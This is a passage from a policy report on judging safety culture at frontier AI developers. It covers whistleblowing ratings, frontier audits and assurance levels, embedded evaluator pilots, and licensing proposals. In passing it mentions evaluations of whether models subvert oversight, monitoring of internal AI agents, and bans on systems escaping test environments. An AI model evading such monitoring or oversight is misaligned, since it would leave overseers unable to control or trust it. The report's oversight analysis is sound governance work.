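Perhaps the most useful result for an assessor is that none of the nine companies got any points for tracking how its whistleblowing system performs, including how quickly it investigates reports, how often people appeal and how many suffer retaliation. The institute notes that Microsoft, Siemens and Volkswagen publish yearly whistleblowing statistics, so this is not an unusual expectation. Only Meta got credit for training staff on its system. Meta also told the institute that it was developing a way to report AI risks. Every report would ultimately reach its Chief AI Officer, among others, which would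 be a problem for an employee whose complaint was about that officer.

### Good policies and poor track records

The institute assesses the quality of a policy separately from the culture around it. For culture, it looks at how companies handled past whistleblowers, their use of non-disclosure agreements, signals from leaders, evidence that staff feel safe, leaks, and departures linked to safety. Evidence from the past 24 months counts double, which rewards companies that reform.

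Unlike the EU Code, it also sets a benchmark of 70% of staff agreeing, in at least one anonymous survey, that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The index's evidence includes no such survey from any of the nine companies. Even if the company-wide result were good, an evaluation team could still be afraid to speak up.

Meta had the widest gap between policy and conduct. Its policy score was reasonable, but reviewers marked it down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy who wrote a memoir criticizing the company. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. An AI researcher at Meta thinking of speaking out would surely take note of her dispute, even though it wasn't about frontier model safety.

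The evidence on other companies is harder to interpret. OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature, and gave sexual discrimination as the reason. A Google DeepMind engineer claims the company unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work. Google disputes his claim. The sheet on Google also includes a sales employee's claim of retaliation, which a judge dismissed. Some of these cases are unrelated to AI risk, and an outsider often can't tell who is right. Large companies also have more employees who might sue, and those lawsuits get more press attention.

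An absence of reported cases is also hard to judge. The institute found no reports of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some reviewers concluded that there was "not much to evaluate", while others gave weight to the clean record. According to the index, China has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers, so staff there may have strong reasons to keep quiet.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its focus on observable practices may undervalue "crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". It also has to assume that what companies tell it is true.

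### Why rate companies this way, and why they might object

Ratings make it harder for a company to call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it. If Anthropic can promise not to silence former employees about safety, other developers need a reason for not doing the same. SaferAI also cites research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. And ratings create a record of dropped commitments that few people would otherwise notice, such as OpenAI's commitment to safety drills.

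It is hard to show that a particular rating changed a company's behaviour. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the index between the winter and summer editions after publishing a more detailed safety framework, but it might have done so anyway because legal deadlines were approaching in Europe and America. xAI, which Fortune (2025) reported was fourth in the winter edition, fell to seventh after failing to return the survey for the first time since the index began. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed poor safety on a lack of regulation and on competition between companies, so he presumably doesn't expect grades to solve the problem.

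A company with a bad grade can fairly object on several grounds, and the raters concede some of them. SaferAI calls its criteria "an aspirational benchmark", which partly explains why the median overall score was 18%. A zero from the institute can mean that a company hasn't disclosed a policy, rather than that it has none. Mistral says it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel, but it scored 0.5 out of 10. The objection about disclosure is weaker from Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which were sent a questionnaire with 16 questions on whistleblowing and didn't return it.

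Companies can also question the institute's neutrality. They score higher on one indicator if they endorse a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and on another if they answer the institute's own survey. Both indicators are outside the governance domain, so they affect the overall grade but not the governance grade.

The hardest objection to answer is that these ratings reward good writing. By SaferAI's calculation, a company that matched the best score on each of the three culture criteria would get 72%, well above Anthropic's score. Its lawyers could achieve this in a week by copying sentences from other companies' documents. NVIDIA and G42, which got top scores on culture, are not among the five developers that SaferAI considers to be at the frontier. SaferAI suggests that such companies may find it easier to publish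 ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. A rater can only give NVIDIA credit for mentioning safety drills, while an auditor inside the company could ask for the date of the last drill and talk to the people who took part.

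## Independent auditors and evaluators working inside the developer

An auditor can ask about a company's safety drills only if the company lets her in, and the terms of her access largely determine what she can learn. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors get deep access to a developer's confidential information, check its claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against relevant standards. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models and would probably get more work if developers adopted the proposal.

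### Why the auditor looks at the whole company

An audit can be right about one system and still mislead people about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. An auditor might establish that a developer's main chatbot is well controlled but never look at an internal research model with much broader permissions. Or the developer might relax a filter a week after the auditor leaves. An assessor of culture could easily make the same mistake by interviewing only the alignment team.

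Auditors would therefore examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. Governance includes culture, along with release decisions, incident response and the division of responsibility.

Brundage and colleagues give two reasons for looking at culture. First, a habit of cutting corners, which might come up in staff interviews, can point to gaps in the technical safeguards. Second, an auditor who knows who wrote a document and what incentives they had can judge how far to trust it. The second reason is probably more important, because most of what an auditor reads comes from the company. In the invented example of the tester's lost warning, the vice-president's form was accurate, but an auditor would give it much less weight once she knew what had happened to managers who delayed launches.

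The proposal treats culture as slow to change, so it calls for thorough periodic reviews instead of continuous monitoring. That seems right in normal times, but one dismissal can change within a day what people are willing to say. The proposal also includes extra reviews after major changes such as new releases and serious incidents, and the sudden departure of a safety team would be a sensible addition.

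### What each assurance level reveals about culture

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can provide. At higher levels, the auditor sees more, stays longer and relies less on the developer's unverified claims.

| Level | Length | Estimated cost | Main evidence about culture | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
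| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Interviews with key staff about structure and reporting lines | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Decision records, escalation logs and interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | A "cross-functional safety culture assessment" | Possibly early 2027 |
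| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Unannounced inspections and short-notice interviews | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are rough estimates, and the last two dates assumed that significant investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

At AAL-1, the auditor reads the organisation chart and asks key staff who reports to whom. She largely accepts what the company tells her and can't tell whether its practice matches its documents. She would learn that the head of safety is allowed to object to a release, but not whether anyone takes those objections seriously. For assessing culture, this is only a little better than rating published documents.

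AAL-2 is the first level at which an auditor compares practice with policy. She reads release checklists and records of how staff escalated problems, and she interviews people in safety, security, policy and product teams. She examines only a sample, and assumes that the rest of the company is similar and that nobody is deceiving her. She could find the tester's warning and ask why it went no further, but only if her sample included the manager's log.

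A full culture assessment appears only at AAL-3. At that level, the auditor may examine any system, process or decision and interview all relevant staff. She also has continuous access to internal communications about safety and reviews major decisions as the company makes them. She could therefore read the tester's warning before the launch instead of reconstructing the story months later.

At AAL-4, several independently selected teams make unannounced inspections and interview staff at short notice, leaving managers little time to prepare them. These measures mainly target deliberate deception. For instance, the proposed whistleblower rewards are for revealing theft or hidden computing power, so an employee who reported retaliation would not qualify.

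The culture assessment comes oddly late. AAL-3 is difficult mostly for technical reasons, such as proving how a company used all its computing power, but interviewing staff about whether they feel able to object requires no such technology. A developer could commission a culture review this year alongside an AAL-2 audit. One reason to wait is that an AAL-2 auditor cannot insist on seeing everyone, so a company could steer her towards its happier teams. But a limited review that states this weakness would be much more useful than none.

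### Embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines how such assessments could work. It focuses on the risks of a company's internal use of AI, but several of its design choices would also determine what an evaluator could learn about culture.

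**Access to staff.** Evaluators could conduct interviews, send questionnaires, attend meetings and read messaging channels. Charnock and colleagues want them to have the same access as employees who do similar risk work or as senior alignment researchers, and want the developer to explain any refusal. This would leave a gap in an assessment of culture. Senior researchers can't normally read colleagues' pay reviews or complaint files, so evaluators with the same access would see little direct evidence about incentives or retaliation.

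Employees may tell an onsite reviewer about concerns that they haven't raised with management. Charnock and colleagues mention this while discussing risks to the developer's confidential information, but it is also one of the best reasons for someone assessing speak-up culture to work onsite. Some of the precautions they suggest would discourage such conversations, including supervising evaluators, monitoring their activity and keeping them away from unrelated teams, because few engineers will confide in a reviewer who is being supervised.

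Evaluators can't promise complete confidentiality either, because a court might order them to hand over their records. One court ordered Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a security breach.

An assessment could last for a fixed period, for as long as the evaluators need, or indefinitely. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after serious incidents. This would suit culture well, because staff can be on their best behaviour for a six-week visit, while an evaluator who stays through three launches can see what happens to people who object. But evaluators who spend a year in the same office may become too friendly with the developer's staff to criticise them.

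The options for publication range from no disclosure to a detailed report, and Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every quarter. The evaluator would have editorial control. The developer could remove only narrowly defined sensitive information, and would have to say afterwards which recommendations it will adopt. Charnock and colleagues also mention that a contract could let a developer withdraw before publication. Such a clause would undermine a culture review, because a company with a bad culture would have the strongest reason to use it.

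**Escalation.** Findings would go first to a senior employee responsible for safety. Serious or unresolved ones would go to the board or another oversight body, and to a government body as a last resort. In a culture review, evaluators might find that the senior employee is the problem, so they would need to be able to report directly to the board.

The recommended minimum scope covers the monitoring of internal AI agents, the restrictions on them and the alignment of models. It doesn't list culture, but monitoring includes whether staff escalate and review warnings properly. An evaluator could trace how staff handled each of 20 warnings from the monitoring system, which would be decent evidence of how the company treats bad news.

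### The 2026 pilots

Charnock and colleagues describe two early pilots, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In November, two more evaluators, Transluce and Apollo Research, published the terms of their work at OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), respectively.

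| Evaluator and developer | Staff | Length | Access | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic, March | One person | Three weeks | Some internal monitoring systems | Monitoring of AI agents |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August | A small team | Six days | Records of agents' activity, but not the model involved | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident |
| METR at Anthropic, August–October | About 2.5 full-time | Eleven weeks | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research |
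| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Not given | Six weeks | A handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI's alignment evaluations |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November | Six people | Four months | Limited to what the work requires | Whether models subvert oversight |

None of them was about culture. The evaluators may well have formed opinions about it, since 15 interviews are enough to notice whether people seem nervous, but nobody asked them to report on it.

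These assessments have grown quickly. The March pilot took three person-weeks, and METR's autumn assessment took just under 28. Apollo's will take about 100 person-weeks if all six people work full-time.

### What the chief executives promised

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the commitment, under which the evaluators would verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments" and report incidents. This comes closer to assessing culture than anything in the pilots, because evaluators have to watch how people behave to verify that a company follows its practices. Sam Altman then promised similar access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, according to Charnock and colleagues.

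Anthropic has done more to carry out its promise. It announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

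In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short, but praises the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with broader and deeper access.

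These engagements suggest that the estimate for AAL-2 was somewhat optimistic. By the middle of 2026, when AAL-2 audits were supposed to be feasible, the only completed pilot had involved one person for three weeks. METR's autumn assessment was as long as an AAL-2 audit and included staff interviews, but it measured the pace of research. An AAL-2 audit would also have to cover the company's safety practices. AAL-3 by early 2027 looks unlikely, at least at OpenAI, because an auditor at that level decides what to examine.

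### Who pays and who chooses

Many assessment organisations are small, so a single developer's fees can make up much of their income. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls the current funding unsustainable for this reason. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to fund the audit.

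METR and Transluce already do this in part. Neither accepts payment for its embedded work, although Anthropic gave METR free use of its models and OpenAI provides Transluce with computing power and office space. Donors have to cover the salaries instead, which would be hard to sustain for years at several companies. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

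An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs its permission to return. In the discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a contributor from Redwood Research says that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" for Redwood but would not threaten its existence. It would threaten the existence of an organisation that does little except embedded assessments, so such an organisation might hesitate to publish a harsh judgement of its host.

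Gyges thinks METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. He also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks don't have the power to remove their supervisors.

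The objection about social ties is especially serious for assessments of culture. A researcher can rerun a colleague's test and get a result that doesn't depend on friendship, but friendship can much more easily affect a judgement about whether a friend's manager bullies people. But people who know the industry well may hear things a stranger would not. Using separate teams from different organisations, at least one from outside this social circle, would help with both problems.

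The developer also chooses the assessor. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, and countries can likewise refuse individual nuclear inspectors. But a company could reject someone because she asks awkward questions and give security as the reason. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. Evaluators could also help by publishing how many people a developer has turned down.

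### Who controls what the public learns

METR could freely share its broadest conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and did so at the top of the report. Anthropic said it made them to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

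A House of Commons committee then asked about the redactions, and Anthropic declined to provide the unredacted report. The company's head of UK and Ireland accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off (White, 2026).

Findings about culture should need far fewer redactions, because learning that a company's testers are afraid of their manager wouldn't help a rival build a better model. Readers could fairly be suspicious if a developer removed such a finding, claiming it would help competitors. However, OpenAI's agreement with Transluce lets OpenAI request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could include staff survey results. Transluce can disclose whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version.

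One of OpenAI's terms would be a much bigger obstacle for a culture assessor. According to the statement Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule makes sense for technical facts, since an engineer in casual conversation may misremember how a monitoring system works. But for culture, what employees say is often the evidence. If five engineers tell an evaluator that they would not dare to delay a launch, she can't confirm their fear from logs, so she has to ask OpenAI to attest that its staff are afraid. Her request might also help managers work out who had spoken to her. A culture assessor would need a different rule, perhaps one that let her publish what several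 people had independently told her, without naming them.

### Who accredits the assessors

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examines whether it should become a profession. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialist endorsements. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that supervises the auditors of American public companies, would oversee the programme. This non-profit would need government approval for its standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office to run an accreditation scheme for evaluators.

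For now, evaluators mostly rely on disclosure. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. This will let readers compare engagements, but it doesn't certify that anyone is competent.

Skill in assessing culture is a particular gap. Anthropic's first criterion for evaluators is expertise in assessing the capabilities of frontier models, and the 2026 pilots needed that expertise. But someone who is very good at detecting a deceptive model may not know how to interview a frightened employee. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors bring in subcontractors for skills they lack, so a lead auditor could hire people who have reviewed culture at banks or nuclear plants. An endorsement in organisational assessment would help clients find qualified people.

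### Public or private assessors

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, including non-profits, partly because governments may lack the technical expertise, staff and speed to do everything themselves. The AI Office's evaluation unit, for example, has 36 people. But they expect AAL-4 would probably need government involvement, for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information.

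Stein and colleagues (2024) compared auditing in nine other settings to decide who should audit advanced AI. They recommend that public bodies be directly involved in safety-critical audits that need deep access to a model. They think a private market under public oversight may be more efficient for audits of governance, which other industries already know how to do. A culture review would presumably count as a governance audit.

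This division makes sense on expertise, since many private firms know how to study an organisation. It is less convincing on access, because a company can end a private auditor's contract, and a culture assessor is more likely than most auditors to find something that embarrasses the people who signed it. Public oversight would help only if the public body saw the full findings. Under the AAL-3 proposal, an oversight body receives unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself, which is more access than Anthropic gave the House of Commons committee.

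Audits required by law would not necessarily be useful. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights non-profit, warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important causes of risk or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, and says the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An audit of risk culture could fail in the same way if the auditor only had to confirm that a whistleblower policy exists.

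An earlier report by CDT (2025) recommends that those who commission an assessment decide what it is for, and then check that the assessor is independent enough for that purpose. It also recommends that assessors disclose their methods and assumptions, and that specific, easily checked questions not crowd out broader inquiry. In an audit of culture, this means that the auditor should report how many people she spoke to, who selected them and whether a manager was present, and should be free to follow up on what they told her.

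California's SB 53 protects risk staff who report a danger to certain recipients, but private evaluators aren't on the list. An engineer who tells someone from METR about a danger may therefore have less protection than one who tells a government official.

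## Licensing and supervision proposals that would review culture

A licensing authority could make a developer's license depend partly on how its staff treat risk, whereas embedded evaluators need the developer's permission to do their work. Nobody has published a full legal test of this kind. Two proposals mention safety culture as part of a system in which an authority could stop AI development, but neither sets the standard a developer would have to meet. Several other licensing and supervision plans leave culture out.

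### Affirmative safety

Affirmative safety comes closest to a culture test. It requires a developer to show a regulator that its activities keep severe risks below set limits, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that anything is dangerous. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) suggests illustrative limits, such as 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, but gives no time period for them. The American nuclear standard it cites does include a time period, requiring a reactor design to have an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

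The developer would support its case with technical evidence about the model's outputs, internal workings and training, and with evidence about the organisation's information security, safety culture and capacity to respond to emergencies. A regulator could require developers to provide evidence of their safety culture or to "receive sufficiently high scores on safety culture assessments conducted by independent parties".

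The requirement is optional, and there is no scale on which a score could be "sufficiently high". A regulator could also accept the developer's own evidence, which might be no more than written policies, instead of an independent score. Wasil and colleagues point to a more demanding model, the International Atomic Energy Agency's reviews of nuclear plants, in which outside experts visit the site, interview and survey staff, and examine past decisions.

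Wasil and colleagues agree with NIST that development and deployment should stop while risks are unacceptable. They write that a regulator would ideally review culture alongside the technical evidence to decide whether a company is managing its risks well enough. A poor culture could therefore contribute to a decision to stop a developer, though they don't say whether it could be the only reason.

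A regulator with a risk limit of 1 in 100,000 would need to try to factor in a developer's culture score, although it isn't obvious how. Suppose a developer's tests put a risk at 1 in 200,000, which is half the limit, but there is a 1% chance that staff suppressed a result that would have put it at 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then 0.99 × 0.000005 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 1.5 in 100,000. That is over the limit, and two-thirds of it comes from the possibility of a suppressed result. No staff survey can produce a figure like that 1%, but a regulator could still reasonably demand a larger safety margin from a company whose testers are afraid to report problems.

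### A treaty with culture audits

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers of these models would face audits of the models, security and governance. Accredited private bodies could carry out the governance audits, which should assess whether a developer has "sufficient risk management procedures and a safety culture".

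They quote the International Atomic Energy Agency's definition of safety culture and cite David Manheim's *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023). The definition makes safety "an overriding priority", which is stricter than the "balanced" approach in the EU Code. An auditor can use a definition to decide what to look for, but a licensing authority also needs a threshold for refusing permission.

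The treaty would have governments make sure that work on a model stops if a national AI safety institute determines that the model itself poses unacceptable risk. Scholefield and colleagues attach no specific consequence to a failed culture audit. Earlier in the paper, though, they suggest that authorities could combine evidence about models, security and governance when deciding whether a company may develop a model above the threshold. Culture might count at that stage, but treaty negotiators would have to settle whether it does.

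They would also have to settle who bears the burden of proof. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model is acceptably safe, which puts the burden on the developer, but the pause applies once an institute has determined that the model is not safe, which puts it on the institute. If an institute were unsure, perhaps because it distrusted the people who ran the tests, the model would not meet the first standard, but the pause would not apply either. The treaty is a distant prospect, since it would need both the United States and China to be effective.

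### Proposals that leave culture out

Wills's proposal in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* would give officials most of the powers that a culture assessor needs, although the paper never mentions culture. Legislators would prohibit companies from certain activities, such as training a model above a computing threshold, unless the companies submit to supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at all levels. They might start with informal guidance, but if they found serious risks, they could delay a deployment, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

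A supervisor with these powers could have found the warning that the hypothetical tester's manager set aside and delayed the launch. It is less clear whether the supervisor could have acted on the manager's attitude alone. Wills's definition of supervision includes consequences for companies that breach legal requirements, so revoking a licence over culture would presumably need a legal requirement about culture.

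Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), in a Wall Street Journal commentary, also take bank supervision as their model. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a blog post attacking their proposal, quotes its main features. Industry fees could fund the supervisor. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, but its expert staff would have some protection from daily politics. Conti-Brown and Werbach point out that bank examiners often sit inside the institutions they oversee. The quoted passages do not mention culture. A supervisor modelled on the European Central Bank would probably ask about it, but one modelled on current American practice might not.

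*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from the campaign group ControlAI, sets out the most detailed licensing plan. A developer would need a licence to train a model using more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Large data centres would need a second type of licence, and companies building applications on a licensed model would need a third. To get a training licence, a developer would submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including how it would shut down a dangerous system. If a developer broke a ban on certain capabilities, such as a system's ability to escape from a test environment, the regulator could take away its licences, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges against it.

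This plan includes no test of culture, so a company could submit an excellent shutdown procedure even if its engineers would all be afraid to use it.

Most other licensing ideas also focus on models. In 2023, GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested that suitable rules for frontier AI "may even include licensing requirements". Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences for advanced models that same year, according to Lawfare. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency, like the one for aviation, that could block model releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

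Culture belongs to a company, so a culture condition would fit more naturally into rules about companies than into rules about particular models or uses. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for company-level rules, which would cover large developers.

### Three legal designs

A legislator could use culture in at least three ways: as a condition for getting a licence, as a condition for keeping one, or as a reason to supervise a company more closely. None of the proposals above describes how developers could appeal, so the last row of the table is a suggestion.

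| | Entry condition | Continuing condition | Trigger for closer supervision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence needed | A recent independent assessment and records of how the company handled past objections | Regular assessments, reports of problems and proof that the company dealt with them | Any credible sign, such as a poor survey or several similar whistleblower reports |
| Burden of proof | The developer must show that its culture is adequate | The authority must prove a breach, using records the developer has to keep | The authority needs only reasonable grounds for concern |
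| Possible sanctions | Refusal, delay or a licence with limits | Orders to fix the problem, fines, limits on releases, suspension or loss of the licence | More interviews, meetings and reporting, but no fine |
| Appeal | An independent tribunal reconsiders the facts; the developer can't start in the meantime | A tribunal reviews the breach; fines wait for its decision, but urgent safety orders don't | A quick review by officials outside the case, then a court if the developer thinks the authority exceeded its powers |

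Appeals would be awkward in all three designs because much of the evidence would come from staff, who might be as easy to identify as the AI Office's whistleblowers. A tribunal could read the full interview notes in private and give the developer only the general findings. That would protect staff but make it harder for the developer to challenge a false accusation.

### The designs applied to one developer

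The developer and the sample conditions below are invented. The developer has 1,500 employees, a thorough safety framework and a chief risk officer who doesn't run research or products. Staff can report concerns anonymously, and the company promises not to retaliate against current or former employees. An outside firm surveys the staff. Across the company, 81% of respondents say they could object to a release without harming their careers. On the team that tests for dangerous capabilities, only 24 of 54 respondents (44%) say so.

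The entry condition could read:

> The authority shall grant a training licence only if the applicant shows that staff who assess severe risks can object to its decisions without retaliation, and that it considers their objections before acting. The applicant shall submit an independent assessment less than 12 months old.

The developer would probably fail. Its policies prove that staff may object, but 30 of the people best placed to find a danger did not say they could object safely. Because the applicant bears the burden of proof, that doubt counts against it. It might still succeed if it could show, for example, that it had delayed two launches after objections and later promoted the people who raised them.

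Refusing a licence would stop the company's next training run even though nobody had found a fault in any of its models. Officials might hesitate to take such a drastic step over one survey and accept a promise to improve instead. An entry condition also works badly for a new company, which has no past objections to show. The authority also learns little about what happens after it grants the licence.

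A continuing condition could be more specific about what the developer must do:

> The licensee shall not retaliate against staff who object to a decision about severe risk. If it has evidence that these staff fear retaliation, it shall tell the authority within 30 days, take effective steps to address the causes, and commission a new independent assessment within nine months.

Under this wording, the developer would be in breach if it hid or ignored the poor survey result, but not for the result itself. If it reported the result on time and the second survey found 45% instead of 44%, the authority would look at what the company had done in between. If the company had only emailed everyone the whistleblower policy again, the authority could easily defend a fine or a limit on new releases. If the company had replaced a feared manager and begun answering every objection in writing, the authority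 would probably give it more time.

The last design would let the authority act sooner and with less proof:

> If the authority has reasonable grounds to believe that staff who assess severe risks fear retaliation, it may, for up to 12 months, interview staff in private, attend release meetings and require 30 days' notice of any release. It shall give written reasons. It may not refuse or revoke a licence on this ground alone.

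The survey clearly meets this test. Supervisors would interview the testers and might trace the fear to a single manager, or to a dismissal two years earlier that people misunderstood. If they found that somebody had suppressed a test result, the authority could delay the release under its ordinary safety rules. If they found nothing, the company would have lost some time but could keep operating. The main weaknesses are that the authority needs enough skilled interviewers and that a company might put up with a year of visits and change nothing.

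Severe sanctions could also make the evidence less reliable, much as a pass mark for surveys would. Employees often own stock in their company, so if it could lose its licence over a poor survey result, a worried tester would have a financial reason to tick "comfortable". That incentive is much weaker if a poor result only leads to a visit from a few interviewers.

For this reason, a trigger for supervision looks like the best place to start, combined with a few specific licence conditions such as a ban on retaliation. Entry conditions make most sense for arrangements that an authority can check easily, such as an anonymous reporting channel that bypasses managers. Broader judgements about culture should probably not decide who gets a licence until assessors have shown they can make them consistently.

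### Objections to culture as a legal test

A company can't easily obey a rule if it doesn't know what would break it. Wills lists uncertainty for industry among the drawbacks of supervision in general, and the uncertainty would be worse for something as hard to define as culture. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes high-level principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", from specific rules. A law could combine the two. A broad duty to let staff raise concerns would cover cases that nobody had foreseen, while a specific duty to answer every written objection before a release would make clear exactly what companies must do. The broad duty would still be vague, which matters a lot if a company can lose its licence for a breach and much less if the breach leads to an interview.

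A related objection is that a company can't adopt a culture on command. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) cites the sociologist Susan Silbey's criticism of engineers who treat culture like an operating system to be installed. A licence condition could encourage this mistake, because the quickest way to satisfy it is to buy a training course. But the paper also describes behaviour that culture makes possible, such as a junior pilot overriding a senior one when safety demands it. An authority can look for equivalents at AI companies without prescribing a particular culture, for example by asking when a junior tester last stopped a launch and what happened to the tester afterwards.

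Officials could use a vague finding about culture to punish a company they dislike. This is a serious risk, particularly if a president can remove the supervisor's leaders. Written reasons, a real appeal and limits on the consequences of a culture finding would all reduce it. In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only where no other form of regulation would work, supervision could achieve the aim, and the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion. Wills thinks frontier AI meets this standard. It is harder to say whether culture does, because a legislator could first try narrower rules, such as stronger protection for whistleblowers.

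Officials can also be too lenient. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, begins with the 2023 failures of First Republic, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, the second, third and fourth largest bank failures in American history. *Experts Everywhere* blames supervisors for missing a basic error, borrowing short-term while lending long-term. If examiners can miss a problem that appears in the accounts, they can also miss a frightened team. Bank failures become public, but the ones supervisors prevent mostly don't, so three collapses can't show whether supervision works on balance. They are still a good reason not to treat a clean culture review as proof of safety.

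Licensing could favor incumbents, because large companies can afford compliance staff and have the most influence over how governments write the rules. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience published one researcher's view that frontier AI will probably need some form of licensing, but only alongside rules to protect competition and some form of legal liability. The cost of a culture review shouldn't be decisive, since even a thorough audit costing a million dollars is minor for a company that spends billions on computing power, and a computing or revenue threshold would exempt most small companies. Small companies may do better in a culture review, because bad news passes through fewer managers. Their lack of a track record is a more serious barrier, which is another reason to avoid a demanding entry condition.

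A company can comply on paper by training its managers to give the right answers and producing a perfect file. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in September 2026 that outside evaluations could end up as a "checkbox exercise". She was talking about tests of models, but her remedies apply to culture too. They include mandatory repair of the problems that assessors find and a clear division of responsibilities (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). An authority should also prefer evidence that the company can't easily write for itself. It could choose the interviewees, speak to them without a manager present, and compare what they say with what happened to ten past warnings. A determined company can still mislead assessors whatever method they use, but this is much harder to do through a year of unannounced questions than in a single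 inspection.

### The planned industry standards body

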